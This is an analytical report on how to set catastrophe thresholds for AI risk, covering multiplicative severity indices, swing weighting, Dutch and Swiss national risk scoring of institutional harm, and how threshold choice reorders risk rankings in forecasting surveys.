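Two gambles can have the same chance of mass death and the same chance of institutional collapse but differ in how likely the two are to happen together. A person who finds such gambles equally bad can add the harms. Someone who thinks it is worse for both to happen together needs a formula that counts the combination as more than the sum of the two harms, and someone who would prefer them to happen together needs one that counts it as less.

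The multiplicative form allows for either possibility:

1 + KV = (1 + Kk₁v₁)(1 + Kk₂v₂)(1 + Kk₃v₃)

The constant K measures how the harms interact. Each harm adds more to the total when the others are already bad if K is positive, and less if K is negative. As K approaches zero, the formula approaches the weighted sum.

Here the weights don't have to add up to 1, so the analyst can't get them by dividing 100 points among the dimensions. Instead, the analyst describes an event that is sure to cause the worst death toll and no other harm, and a gamble that leads either to the worst outcome on every dimension or to no harm at all. The analyst then asks what chance of the worst outcome would make the gamble as bad as the event. An answer of 50 percent gives deaths a weight of 0.5.

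Suppose the weights for deaths, money and institutions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. When every dimension is at its worst, every v is 1 and V must also be 1, so:

1 + K = (1 + 0.5K)(1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.4K)

Multiplying this out, cancelling and dividing by K gives 0.06K² + 0.47K + 0.2 = 0, which has solutions of about −0.45 and −7.38. According to *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975), K lies between −1 and 0 when the weights add up to more than 1, so K is about −0.45 here. (If the weights add up to less than 1, K is positive.) The table gives the resulting severities.

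| Dimensions at their worst | Sum of the weights | Overall severity |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Money and institutions | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Deaths and money | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Deaths and institutions | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.00 |

The worst financial loss gives a severity of 0.3 by itself but adds only 0.23 if deaths are already at their worst. Someone might want it to add less in that case because a country that has lost that many people is already close to the worst state they can imagine.

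### An index that resembles an either-or threshold

If every weight is 1 and K is −1, the multiplicative form becomes:

1 − V = (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)(1 − v₃)

When any score reaches 1, the right-hand side is zero and V is 1, so any one harm at its worst makes the whole event as bad as possible, however small the others are. This is a limiting case, because Keeney's theorem requires weights below 1 and K above −1, but it shows that an either-or threshold is close to one extreme of the same family of formulas.

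The formula becomes useful for near misses if the threshold is slightly below 1. Suppose 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage counts as the worst level, scores rise in proportion to the harm, and an event is catastrophic at a severity of 0.95 or more. The attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage scores 0.9 on both dimensions, so its severity is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.99, and it is catastrophic. An attack with 45 deaths and no damage has a severity of 0.9, so it is not. An attack with 26 deaths and $500 million of damage has a severity of 0.76, so it is not catastrophic either, although it met the threshold under the simple index of $20 million per death.

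This rule may be closer to what many people want from a threshold, because it includes events that come close to the limit for two kinds of harm and excludes those that get only halfway on each. But few legislators or judges would find it easy to follow. It also slightly lowers the limit for a single harm, since 48 deaths alone would pass.

### Swing weights

People often choose weights by asking which kind of harm is more important, but they can't usefully answer that until they know how much of each harm is at stake. Few people would say that one broken leg is worse than losing $10 trillion, even though lives may matter more than money in general. Keeney makes the same point about security and civil liberties in *Countering Terrorism*, where he writes that "it is the degree of each that matters".

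Suppose a committee considers deaths twice as important as money and gives them twice the weight in a weighted sum. The table shows what this implies for different ranges, assuming scores rise in proportion to harm.

| Range for deaths | Range for money | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 to $1 billion | $20 million |
| 0 to 100 | 0 to $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 0 to 1 million | 0 to $100 billion | $200,000 |

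The committee's opinion is the same in every row, but the value of a death that it implies varies by a factor of 10,000. Baron (2000) reports in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that Keeney called this neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake".

Swing weighting avoids the mistake by tying each weight to a stated change. The analyst might ask which of three changes would be worst: going from no deaths to 1,000, from no damage to $20 billion, or from normal elections to a national election that the government cancels and doesn't replace for a year. The worst change gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion to how bad they are. If someone gives 100 to the deaths, 80 to the election and 60 to the money, dividing each by the total of 240 gives weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 for a weighted sum.

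These answers imply about $33 million per death, because 1,000 deaths count for as much as $33 billion. They also make the cancelled election as bad as 800 deaths. The analyst should point out both figures and ask whether the person meant them. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, the $20 billion loss would have received 141 points and ranked first. Baron notes that people in earlier experiments on health raised no serious objections when researchers asked them to resolve such inconsistencies.

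Swing weights reduce the range problem but don't eliminate it. In an experiment by Gregory Fischer, which Baron describes, people weighed a range of salaries for a job against a range of vacation days. When the vacation range doubled from 10 days to 20, its weight relative to salary should have doubled too. People who rated importance directly didn't change their weights at all. Those who used swing weights did, but not by enough, according to Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995).

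The problem is probably worse for institutional damage, because the two ends of its range are descriptions. If the worst level is "democratic collapse", one person may imagine a coup that lasts six months and another a permanent dictatorship. Even a perfect weighting method would then combine answers to different questions. The descriptions need to specify who is affected, how badly and for how long before anyone assigns a weight.

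Analysts have nevertheless built models that include political values. *A Value Model for Evaluating Homeland Security Decisions* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2011) used earlier research and a survey to develop objectives, measures and trade-offs for spending on protection against terrorism. A later version lists protecting civil liberties as an objective alongside limiting deaths, damage to infrastructure and costs. The model is meant for comparing security programmes, where officials can see how much each option would restrict liberty, but a catastrophe threshold has to apply to events that nobody has yet imagined in detail.

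### Are deaths worse when institutions have failed?

The formulas above depend on two further conditions, which are weaker than additive independence. Under preferential independence, the trade-off between two harms doesn't depend on the level of the third. If someone thinks $1 billion of damage is as bad as 50 deaths while the courts are working, they must still think so after the courts have collapsed. Under utility independence, a person's attitude to gambles on one harm doesn't depend on the levels of the others. If someone thinks 600 certain deaths are as bad as a coin toss between no deaths and 1,000, they must think so whether the event also causes no damage or $20 billion of damage.

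Under the theorem Keeney describes, an index of three harms must be either additive or multiplicative if three conditions hold. One harm, such as deaths, must be utility independent of the other two. Deaths and money together must be preferentially independent of institutional damage, and deaths and institutional damage together must be preferentially independent of money. Checking each condition involves only a trade-off between two harms or a gamble on one, so decision-makers should be able to judge whether the conditions hold, as *Multiplicative Utility Functions* argues.

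Deaths and institutional failure probably compound each other. If an attack kills 1,000 people and the government survives, officials can help the injured, find the attackers and prevent a second attack. If the government falls, relatives may never learn what happened, and a new regime may use the deaths as an excuse for repression. Someone who accepts this might choose weights of 0.4 for deaths and 0.2 each for money and institutions. K is then about 0.93, and institutional collapse adds 0.27 to the severity of an event with the worst death toll, but only 0.2 if nobody dies.

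However, part of this apparent interaction is just additional deaths. If 300 injured people die because no government is left to run the hospitals, the death toll rises from 1,000 to 1,300, and the score for deaths should already include them. Raising K because of those deaths as well would count them twice. A positive K is justified only by harm that remains after every dimension has been fully scored, such as the loss of any chance of justice.

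A worked example in Panchal shows how strong an interaction can be. A fire department wanted to know how much it mattered if its fire engines and ladder trucks arrived late. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, the longest delay for the ladder trucks scored 0.24 if the engines arrived at once, and the longest delay for the engines scored 0.16 if the ladder trucks did. When both were as late as possible, the severity was 1, which is 0.6 more than the two separate scores added together. The interaction is presumably this large because either kind of vehicle can do something useful alone, but a fire that neither reaches will burn unchecked. Courts, elections and a free press may be similar, in that each can partly make up for the failure of another.

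Preferential independence is less plausible for catastrophes. When insurers and courts are working, $1 billion of property damage mostly means claims and rebuilding. After a government collapses, the same damage may leave families without shelter for years. A person could reasonably judge one death to be as bad as $20 million of damage in normal times but only $10 million after a collapse, and no additive or multiplicative index can represent that view. The multiplicative form also has only one interaction constant, K, so it can't represent deaths and institutional damage as compounding while representing deaths and money as overlapping.

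Formulas with a separate constant for each combination of harms are more flexible, but they require many more judgements. Keeney describes a study in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings by cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The formula needed eight constants for just these three factors. The researchers then showed each pilot 40 pairs of landing conditions, compared the pilots' choices with the formula's predictions, and found the match satisfactory. But these pilots had landed in many kinds of weather, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

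Keeney suggests that the simpler forms can be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly, or that analysts can use different formulas for different parts of the range. For a catastrophe threshold, that could mean one index for events in which institutions survive and a separate level for those in which they don't. The index would add deaths and money at a stated rate, so the attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage would count. A named institutional event, such as a cancelled national election, would count by itself. Lawmakers would have to put a monetary value on deaths, as governments already do, but not on elections. This threshold would still miss an attack that killed 30 people, caused $300 million of damage and kept a tenth of the country from voting.

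## How do governments combine them in national risk assessments?

The Netherlands and Switzerland assess political harm together with deaths and money. Dutch analysts put each kind of harm in one of five classes, and a threat counts as disrupting society if it seriously affects at least one of six national interests. Swiss officials convert every kind of harm into francs and add up the amounts. They value a lasting loss of public confidence in the state at CHF 87 billion, the same as about 11,800 deaths. But the Swiss method caps how much political harm can count, and the Dutch one depends more on how many institutions suffer than on how badly they suffer.

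### The Dutch classes

The current Dutch assessment, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), covers more than 60 scenarios, from floods to espionage. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network run by seven research bodies and government agencies, including both Dutch intelligence services, wrote it. Experts rate each scenario on 18 criteria, grouped under six national interests such as physical safety, economic security, and social and political stability. The table shows the classes for three of the criteria, with the last column simplified.

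| Class | Deaths | Costs | Harm to the democratic constitutional order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Limited | Fewer than 10 | Under €50 million | Minor damage to one or two institutions |
| B. Substantial | 10 to 100 | Up to €500 million | Minor damage to three or four |
| C. Serious | 100 to 1,000 | Up to €5 billion | Major damage to one or two |
| D. Very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to €50 billion | Major damage to at least half of three or four |
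| E. Catastrophic | More than 10,000 | Over €50 billion | Damage to all five, major for at least three |

The levels for deaths and costs both rise tenfold at each step, so the implied exchange rate stays at €5 million per death, unlike in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The Dutch costs also include lost income, so if a cyberattack stopped a carmaker's production, the income lost would count in full.

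The network considers a threat disruptive to society if at least one of the six interests reaches class C. Presumably one criterion at that level is enough. This makes it an either-or threshold, which could be met by 100 deaths, €500 million in costs or, for example, major damage to the courts. A law like California's could likewise set a separate level for institutional damage. But passing the Dutch threshold doesn't automatically trigger any action, because the assessment only informs the government's security strategy.

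### Five institutions and two grades of damage

Analysts score harm to democracy by grading the damage to five parts of the Dutch constitutional order as none, minor or major. The parts are elected representatives, public administration, the police and public order system, independent courts, and constitutional rights. Under the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), damage to the courts is major if, for example, parliament takes decisions that violate the separation of powers. Damage to rights is major if parliament approves their loss, or if extremists, criminals or parts of the government make it impossible to exercise them across a substantial area.

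These tests are much more concrete than the survey's "Breakdown of democratic institutions", and two analysts could use them to argue about a case. But they still cover a very wide range of damage. Damage to the courts also counts as major if a considerable part of parliament makes statements that question the work of judges, so angry speeches about judges could get the same grade as a law that abolished judicial independence.

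The class then depends mainly on how many institutions are damaged, and only a little on how badly. Suppose parliament voted to end national elections permanently. That would do major damage to two institutions, representation and rights, but would score only a C, the class for 100 to 1,000 deaths. The score would rise to D or E only if the analysts also found damage to the administration, the police or the courts. They probably would, since governments that end elections usually interfere with the courts too.

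Duration has a similarly uneven effect. If the damage is minor but lasts more than six months in every institution affected, the score goes up by one class. The guide has no such increase for major damage, so a takeover that lasts a year can get the same score as one that lasts fifty.

### Political scenarios in the Dutch results

Two of the assessment's nine themes deal most directly with institutional damage. One covers polarisation, extremism and terrorism, and the other covers interference in Dutch democracy. None of the 18 scenarios in these themes ranks above "serious" for overall impact. The storming of parliament by hostage-takers, the infiltration of public administration and a Russian campaign to inflame the debate on migration are all rated serious, as are a snowstorm and a flu epidemic. A flood from the sea and a new pandemic like COVID-19 rank as catastrophic.

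This is partly because of the scenarios the analysts chose. The scoring guide lists a coup as a possible cause of damage to democracy, but neither theme includes one. The number of interests a scenario affects probably matters too. According to the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, natural disasters can affect five of the six national interests, while most of the extremism scenarios do their worst damage to one, social and political stability. Any overall score that rises with the number of interests affected will tend to keep political scenarios out of the top levels, even when they severely damage that one interest.

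Political harm ranks higher when likelihood is counted as well as impact. The experts rated the Russian campaign "very likely", which means at least a 50 percent chance within five years. It was therefore among the nine scenarios that ranked highest on impact and likelihood combined, along with heatwaves, hurricanes and an attack on a cloud computing provider.

### Swiss francs

The Swiss method, described in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026), has 12 damage indicators. Between 6 and 25 experts attend a workshop on each scenario. For most indicators, they write down their own estimates, explain them to each other and then try to agree on a value. The office converts the results into francs at fixed rates, including:

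- CHF 7.4 million for a death
- CHF 500,000 for a life-threatening injury
- CHF 500 for each day that a person goes without an essential supply such as drinking water
- CHF 330,000 for each square kilometre of damaged ecosystem, for each year the damage lasts

These rates are meant to approximate what society would pay to avoid one more unit of harm. Four indicators have no such unit: violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation, and loss of public confidence in government. For these, the experts choose from a scale of written descriptions. The table gives shortened versions of six of the eight steps for public confidence, with each amount converted into deaths at CHF 7.4 million per death.

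| Step | Loss of confidence | Amount | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days of critical reporting and negative posts | CHF 27 million | 4 |
| 4 | Up to several weeks, with large demonstrations | CHF 870 million | 120 |
| 5 | Several weeks, with isolated mass demonstrations or even strikes | CHF 2.7 billion | 360 |
| 6 | Several weeks of considerable damage to general confidence, with nationwide demonstrations and long strikes | CHF 8.7 billion | 1,200 |
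| 7 | Several months, with general strikes | CHF 27 billion | 3,600 |
| 8 | Lasting or irreversible, with people organising public life themselves | CHF 87 billion | 11,800 |

The office takes the amounts from its scale for lost assets, not from a study of what confidence in government is worth to Swiss people. It values step 7 at CHF 27 billion because that is the average for the seventh class of asset losses, so the value of a political harm depends on which step its description is assigned to. The rubric in the survey by Saeri and colleagues works the same way, but the Swiss amounts are easier to challenge because the office publishes them. Anyone who thinks that months of general strikes are not as bad as 3,600 deaths can identify which step should be moved.

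The steps are also far apart. Steps 6 and 7 differ by CHF 18.3 billion, equivalent to about 2,500 deaths, and the choice between them can depend on whether a crisis of confidence lasts weeks or months. Experts would have to predict that duration for a hypothetical crisis.

In the Swiss assessment, experts can enter the actual number of deaths, however large, but the figure for lost confidence in the state can't exceed CHF 87 billion. An attack that killed 12,000 people would therefore outweigh an irreversible loss of confidence. The cap equals a single payment of just under CHF 10,000 for each of Switzerland's roughly 9 million residents. The Americans surveyed by Adserà and colleagues valued free elections at about $13,200 a month. The two figures describe different losses in different countries, but the gap is large enough that the Swiss cap looks low for the end of democracy.

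A more basic weakness is that the indicator measures public confidence rather than whether institutions work. A popular government could close newspapers and fill the courts with its supporters without losing much confidence. A newspaper that exposed corruption might greatly reduce confidence yet leave the country better governed. The Dutch criterion handles both cases better because analysts have to assess what has happened to the courts and to people's rights.

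### How firm are the Swiss amounts?

The Federal Office for Civil Protection warns that its rates may have a crucial effect on the totals and need periodic checks. It also concedes that the weights it uses to rank supplies have "no scientific basis" and that it developed them while applying the method. For example, it counts a day without telecommunications as a tenth of a day without water.

In the latest edition, the office raised the value of a death from CHF 6.2 million to CHF 7.4 million, following newer estimates of the value of a statistical life. It reports no change to the amounts for public confidence. If those stayed the same, the worst loss of confidence now counts as much as 11,800 deaths, down from 14,000, although nobody had decided that confidence mattered less.

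A good check would be to vary the rates and see which scenarios change places. If the office doubled the amounts on the confidence ladder, the plotted damage from a purely political crisis would double, while a flood that left confidence intact would stay where it was. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2020* (2020), the previous edition, included sensitivity analyses in its chapter on interpreting the results. The matching chapter in the new edition has sections on uncertainty and on catastrophe aversion, which the office calls risk aversion.

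Risk aversion used to have a much larger effect. In an earlier analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection sorted events into five size classes and multiplied their risks by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, with the highest factor for the largest events. It treated the multiplied figures as the real basis for planning, so a crisis in the top class would have counted a hundred times as much as the same damage spread over many events in the lowest class. Readers of the 2026 edition are asked to allow for risk aversion themselves when they interpret the results.

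### One disrupted election, scored twice

An invented example shows how the two methods reach a result differently. Suppose an extremist group spreads forged recordings of candidates before a national election and threatens the people who run polling stations. Voting becomes impossible across much of the country, and a court orders a new election two months later. Nobody dies. The costs are 300 million euros or francs, and 400,000 people stay home from work for two days because of the threats. Protests continue for several weeks, with a few mass demonstrations and some strikes.

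| What happens | Dutch class | Swiss amount |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of 300 million | B | CHF 300 million |
| 400,000 people stay home for two days | A | CHF 400 million |
| Voting is impossible across a large area | C | No indicator of its own |
| Several weeks of protest and lost confidence | A at most | CHF 2.7 billion |
| Result | Serious on one criterion | CHF 3.4 billion |

In the Dutch method, the lost votes decide the outcome because extremists have made it impossible to exercise a constitutional right across a substantial area. That counts as major damage to rights, which puts the criterion in class C. The protests hardly affect the result, because the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid tells analysts to score unrest as limited, or not at all, if it has no lasting effect on social stability. In the Swiss method, the protests and what they indicate about public confidence make up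 79 percent of the total, and the lost votes count only through their effects on other indicators.

The results are still close. CHF 3.4 billion is equivalent to about 460 deaths, and the Dutch class C covers 100 to 1,000 deaths. Both are well above 50 deaths, so someone who accepted either country's scales would have good reason to count such an election as a catastrophe under a threshold as low as California's.

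Neither result is very stable. A Dutch analyst might object that one disrupted election is an incident and not the structural damage the guide requires. The criterion would then not apply, and the highest remaining score would be a B. Another might think the damage to public administration was major too, because so many officials had been too frightened to work. If three institutions were affected, the score would be a D. The Swiss total would be CHF 1.6 billion if the experts put the loss of confidence one step lower, and CHF 9.4 billion if they put it one step higher.

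Switzerland partly addresses this by having experts meet again after the separate workshops to compare scenarios and correct inconsistencies. They may move a rating by no more than one unit up or down. This should catch cases where one group was much harsher than another, but moving up one unit on the confidence ladder roughly triples the amount, so even a permitted correction can change the total a lot.

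### How likely is an attack?

The methods also differ on likelihood. Dutch experts place deliberate attacks on the same five-step probability scale as floods, from less than 0.05 percent to more than 50 percent in five years. Swiss experts estimate the frequency of natural disasters and accidents, but not of attacks. The Federal Office for Civil Protection explains that attackers are unpredictable and react to new security measures, threats change quickly, and there are too few cases for statistics. It cites a 2011 paper by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox on how probabilistic risk assessment can mislead terrorism analysts.

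Instead, the experts give each attack a plausibility score from 1 to 5. Half of the score depends on signs that someone intends to carry out the attack and is able to, including similar past attacks, and half depends on how feasible the attack would be. If the election scenario scored 4 for intent and 3 for feasibility, its plausibility would be 3.5, and it would appear on a chart of deliberate attacks at 3.5 and CHF 3.4 billion.

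Swiss officials can compare an attack's damage with an earthquake's, but not its overall risk, because a plausibility score of 3.5 can't be converted into an average number of years between events. The Dutch can rank the two together, but only by using a probability that rests mostly on judgement. The Swiss approach is enough to set a catastrophe threshold, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to pass it.

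### The British level, and the scenarios Switzerland leaves out

The top level of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register begins at 1,000 deaths, while the highest class on both the Dutch and Swiss scales requires more than 10,000. An attack that killed 2,000 people would therefore be catastrophic in the United Kingdom, "very serious" in the Netherlands and in the sixth of eight classes in Switzerland.

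This is odder given the countries' populations. Britain's level of 1,000 deaths is about 1 in 69,000 of its population, while the Dutch and Swiss level of 10,000 is about 1 in 1,800 of the Dutch and 1 in 900 of the Swiss. If a catastrophe were an event that overwhelmed a country's ability to cope, the smaller countries should have the lower levels. The money levels are closer together, at tens of billions of pounds in Britain, €50 billion in the Netherlands and CHF 50 billion in Switzerland, but a loss of that size would be much harder for Switzerland to absorb than for Britain.

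These figures have influenced AI policy. The Frontier Model Forum cites the British figures as an example of how governments define large-scale risks. It similarly describes the economic damage its members' safety policies cover as tens of billions of dollars. Its summary of the severity of those risks mentions harm to people and economic damage but not damage to institutions, which the Dutch and Swiss governments had been scoring for years.

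Switzerland also deliberately leaves the worst events out of its comparison. For each hazard, experts outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario, but they score only the major one. The office describes the extreme scenarios as catastrophic for the whole country and "barely conceivable", and worries that their huge damage totals would dominate the priorities without helping anyone plan. Leaving them out is sensible for an agency that has to train rescue workers. Doing the same for AI risk would defeat most of the purpose of a catastrophe threshold, because many people who want one are worried about events that have never happened.

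### Damage that builds up slowly

The Dutch Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid recognises that foreign influence often works through many small acts, some of them legal, such as investments and cultural exchanges. No single act has to threaten national security, but together they may, over time, leave a country dependent on another state. The network considers such campaigns impossible to capture in a single scenario, so it describes some of them as dormant threats, which may become serious in 10 to 20 years.

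Dormant threats receive no scores. This avoids false precision but leaves them off the chart that compares all the scenarios, so a minister who looked only at the chart would miss them. The Swiss method is more flexible because the experts choose the period for each scenario and can count harm over decades, as they do for invasive species. They could in principle treat the slow decline of a country's courts the same way, although an indicator based on public confidence might barely register it.

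### AI in the current editions

None of the nine Dutch themes, or the categories within them, is about AI. The experts met in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released that November. The Dutch cabinet's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (June 2026) still confirmed the assessment, and the security strategy based on it, as the framework for the whole government.

The Swiss list is newer but has changed little in this respect. For the 2025 analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection added rockfall, heavy rain and shortages of natural gas, and dropped three older hazards, including the failure of a data centre. AI could still affect the score for the separate cyberattack scenario. If a model gives attackers skills they lacked, an attack becomes more feasible and its plausibility score should rise. But past events also count towards plausibility, which would lower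 the score of any attack that only recently became possible.

Both governments could add AI scenarios without changing their scales, because the damage criteria mostly concern effects on people and institutions, whatever the cause. The Dutch guide already lists disinformation, online intimidation and covert influence among the ways to damage each of the five institutions. An analyst could use the same tests to score a campaign whether AI agents or people ran it.

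A legislature could borrow those tests more easily than the procedure for applying them. A risk scenario specifies in advance who carried out the attack, how it worked and what happened next, so the experts only have to judge how bad the result would be. If a real election failed, a regulator applying a catastrophe threshold would have to establish all of that from evidence, including whether an AI model had contributed.

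## How does the choice of threshold change which risks rank highest?

Raising the threshold favours risks that rarely do harm but can do an enormous amount over risks that often do moderate harm. In a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ranking also depends on which kinds of harm the threshold counts. Power centralisation is among the most severe risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but it drops out almost entirely if only deaths and property damage from a single incident count.

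### When exceedance curves cross

An exceedance curve shows how often harm passes each level. Suppose that industrial accidents in some country kill 50 or more people once every two years on average, and that epidemics do so once every twenty years. Most of these accidents kill only slightly more than 50, while an epidemic that has killed 50 people may well kill thousands. If x is the death toll divided by 50, the average number of events per year that reach x might be:

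Accidents: 0.5 × x^(−1.5)

Epidemics: 0.05 × x^(−0.5)

Under these formulas, a tenfold higher death toll is about 32 times rarer for accidents but only about 3 times rarer for epidemics.

| Threshold | x | Accidents | Epidemics | More frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 1 | Once in 2 years | Once in 20 years | Accidents, 10 to 1 |
| 500 deaths | 10 | Once in 63 years | Once in 63 years | Neither |
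| 1,000 deaths | 20 | Once in 179 years | Once in 89 years | Epidemics, 2 to 1 |
| 5,000 deaths | 100 | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 200 years | Epidemics, 10 to 1 |

At a threshold of x times 50 deaths, accidents are 10/x times as frequent as epidemics, so the two are equally frequent at 500 deaths. A ministry using California's threshold of 50 would rank accidents first, and one using Britain's threshold of 1,000 would rank epidemics first, even if both accepted every number in the table.

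If the formulas hold up to a million deaths, and any larger toll counts as a million, accidents kill an average of about 75 people a year and epidemics about 700. Neither ranking measures average deaths, and the lower threshold puts the less deadly risk first.

The crossing point is also hard to locate because it depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and analysts have few large events to estimate this from. If the exponent for epidemics were −1 instead of −0.5, the curves would cross at 5,000 deaths, and accidents would still rank first at a threshold of 1,000.

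### Nuclear weapons and AI in a 2022 tournament

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that each danger would cause a catastrophe or extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates. The AI figures come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

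| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Nuclear weapons rank highest for catastrophe at every date. They also rank highest for extinction by 2030, but AI ranks highest for extinction by 2050 and 2100. The time limit in a threshold can therefore affect the ranking as much as the number of deaths.

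The ranking seems to change because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by 2100 by the median for catastrophe gives a rough chance of about one in six for AI and one in 54 for nuclear weapons. Forecasters argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people in the Arctic or on isolated Pacific islands were unlikely targets. They disagreed about how much soot from burning cities would cool the climate. Some thought an AI system might use up resources that humans need or make the planet uninhabitable, which would also affect people in remote places. Others replied that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people who live far from everyone else.

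In a survey of participants after the tournament, the ranking of natural and engineered pathogens also depended on the threshold. Superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and engineered pathogens a 0.8 percent chance. For extinction, they ranked engineered pathogens higher, at 0.01 percent compared with 0.0018 percent for natural ones.

The experts' forecasts for 2100 put AI above nuclear weapons at both thresholds. AI experts gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, while nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8 percent and 0.55 percent. But each group, about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts, judged its own field. AI may have ranked first partly because AI experts were more inclined to worry.

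Past accuracy doesn't show which ranking to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on those questions is also weak evidence of who can predict events that have never happened.

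The superforecasters' extinction figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The institute couldn't check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted others' answers gave AI a 0.088 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, slightly above the 0.074 percent that superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear weapons.

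Superforecasters' spending priorities also depended on the question. In the survey after the tournament, when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending on catastrophic risks, they gave nuclear risk the largest share. When they had an extra $10,000 to add to existing efforts, they gave AI the most. A ranking by severity or likelihood leaves out how much other people are already doing about each risk.

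### Later forecasts by the same institute

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. If superforecasters had since doubled their estimate of an AI catastrophe and left their nuclear estimate unchanged, AI would rank first at both levels. Even in 2022, their views depended heavily on how far they expected AI to advance. Those who answered the later survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but they raised it to 1 percent on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070.

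The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from a survey in May and June 2026. It gives no separate figure for nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from it whether superforecasters would still rank them first. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert expects a 10 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause. The typical expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30 percent if it is slow, so another risk could then rank higher.

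The 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance. The experts put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by the same date at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress.

Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 percent chance, slightly more than the experts did. In 2022, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was less than a fifth of the AI experts'. The surveys are four years apart, so changed views may explain some of the difference. But one group can easily be more confident than another that AI will kill 50 people and much less worried that it will kill 800 million, so which group is more pessimistic about AI depends on the threshold.

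### Ranking the expert survey in two ways

Saeri and colleagues chose their five most severe risks by mean severity, the weighted average of the survey's five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a mean of 2.55, which has a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic.

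Mean severity can also be calculated from exceedance probabilities, with the same result. In the example, the chance that harm is at least minor is 80 percent, at least substantial 50 percent, at least severe 20 percent and catastrophic 5 percent. These sum to 1.55, and adding 1 for the lowest level gives 2.55. Mean severity therefore combines the chances of reaching four thresholds, only one of which is catastrophe.

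The published averages alone are enough to separate catastrophe from the three lower thresholds. Subtracting 1 and the chance of catastrophe from the mean, then dividing by three, gives the average chance of passing a lower threshold.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Average chance of passing the three lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 75.8% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 76.0% |
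| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 76.3% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | At most about 76% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 77.1% |

(The figure for misalignment is a maximum because its mean severity was too low for the top five.)

The two columns rank the risks in nearly opposite orders. The differences in the last column are less than two percentage points, so a different sample of experts could easily have changed them. But they explain how false information can rank fifth by mean severity despite a fairly low chance of catastrophe. When ranked by chance of catastrophe, it falls to seventh at best, because misalignment and governance failure (about 14 percent) also move ahead of it.

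The pattern is plausible. False information already misleads people every day, so few experts would expect its harm to be negligible, but it is harder to see how unintentional chatbot errors would kill a million people. Experts disagreed more about misalignment. Some doubted that current systems could have goals of their own, while others thought a disaster was unlikely but could unfold very quickly if it began.

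MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart of the same survey, sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe unless the user selects mean severity. Readers of the chart may therefore prioritize different risks than readers of the paper's list. The chart's default is better for a catastrophe threshold, because mean severity depends mostly on the three lower thresholds.

### Risks that drop out

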